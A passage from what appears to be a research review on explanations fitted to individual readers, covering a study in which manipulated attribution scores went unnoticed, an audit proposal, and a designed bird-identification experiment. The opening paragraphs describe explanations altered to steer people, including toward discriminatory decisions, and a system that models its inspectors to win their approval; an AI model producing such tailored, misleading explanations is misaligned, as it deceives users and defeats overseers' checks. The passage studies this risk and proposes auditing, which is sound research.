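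Participants did not notice the manipulation and rated the altered scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as those from SHAP or LIME, whether the scores steered them towards better decisions or discriminatory ones. Asking readers whether an explanation seems reasonable would therefore not protect them.

This is close to the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant described, in which a system that models its inspectors can tailor its output to win their approval. Li and Yin needed only a few dozen people's recorded decisions and a model that was often wrong about them. An organisation could reduce the risk by letting an auditor recompute the scores with a standard method and compare them with what readers saw. This is easy for an audience-agnostic explanation, but for a fitted one the auditor would also need the user model and a rule for acceptable changes, such as one that allows leaving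 out true statements but forbids inventing scores.

### An experiment that would isolate the fit

None of these experiments shows whether fitting an explanation to an individual helps that person judge advice. The programs did not update their estimates as the reader worked, and most used the same model for every reader. A decisive experiment would compare generic, fitted and wrongly fitted explanations on the same task.

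Identifying birds from photographs would suit this kind of experiment, because people overlook different features and can check a claim by looking at the photograph. Participants would first identify some birds without help. Their mistakes might show that one person tends to ignore the shape of the beak and another the markings on the wings. For each test photograph, experts would write short, true statements about visible features, including some that count against the AI's answer. Every explanation would contain the same number of these statements in the same layout.

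The generic group would see the statements that had helped most people in a pilot. For each participant in the fitted group, a program would pick statements about features that person tends to miss, without information about whether the AI was right. It would update its estimate of what the person misses after each answer. Each participant in the wrongly fitted group would see the statements picked for someone in the fitted group with different weaknesses. The fitted and wrongly fitted groups would see the same explanations overall, and only the match between explanation and reader would differ. A fourth group would see only the AI's advice.

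The test should include photographs where the AI is wrong and the participant would probably have been right. The predicted contrasts in the exercise experiment always used a wrong alternative, so that experiment could not show what happens when a program treats a reader's correct belief as a mistake.

Researchers would need to score right and wrong advice separately, since overall accuracy can hide a rise in overreliance. The main possible results would have different meanings:

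| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The fitted group accepts more right advice and rejects more wrong advice than both other explanation groups | Fitting helps people judge advice |
| The fitted group accepts more right and more wrong advice | Fitting makes advice more persuasive |
| The fitted and wrongly fitted groups do equally well, and both beat the generic group | Something other than the match helps, such as seeing more varied statements |
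| The fitted group beats the wrongly fitted group but not the generic group | A bad fit does harm, and a good fit adds little to a well-chosen generic explanation |

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose each person judges 40 photographs, the AI is wrong on 12 of them, and people reject about half of the wrong advice, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in their underlying rates. Detecting a ten-point difference between two groups with 80% probability would then take about 70 people in each group, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 270.

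The participants should also vary in what they know. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices. If everyone in an experiment overlooks the same features, the generic and fitted explanations will be nearly identical, and a null result would reveal little about experts and novices who use the same program.
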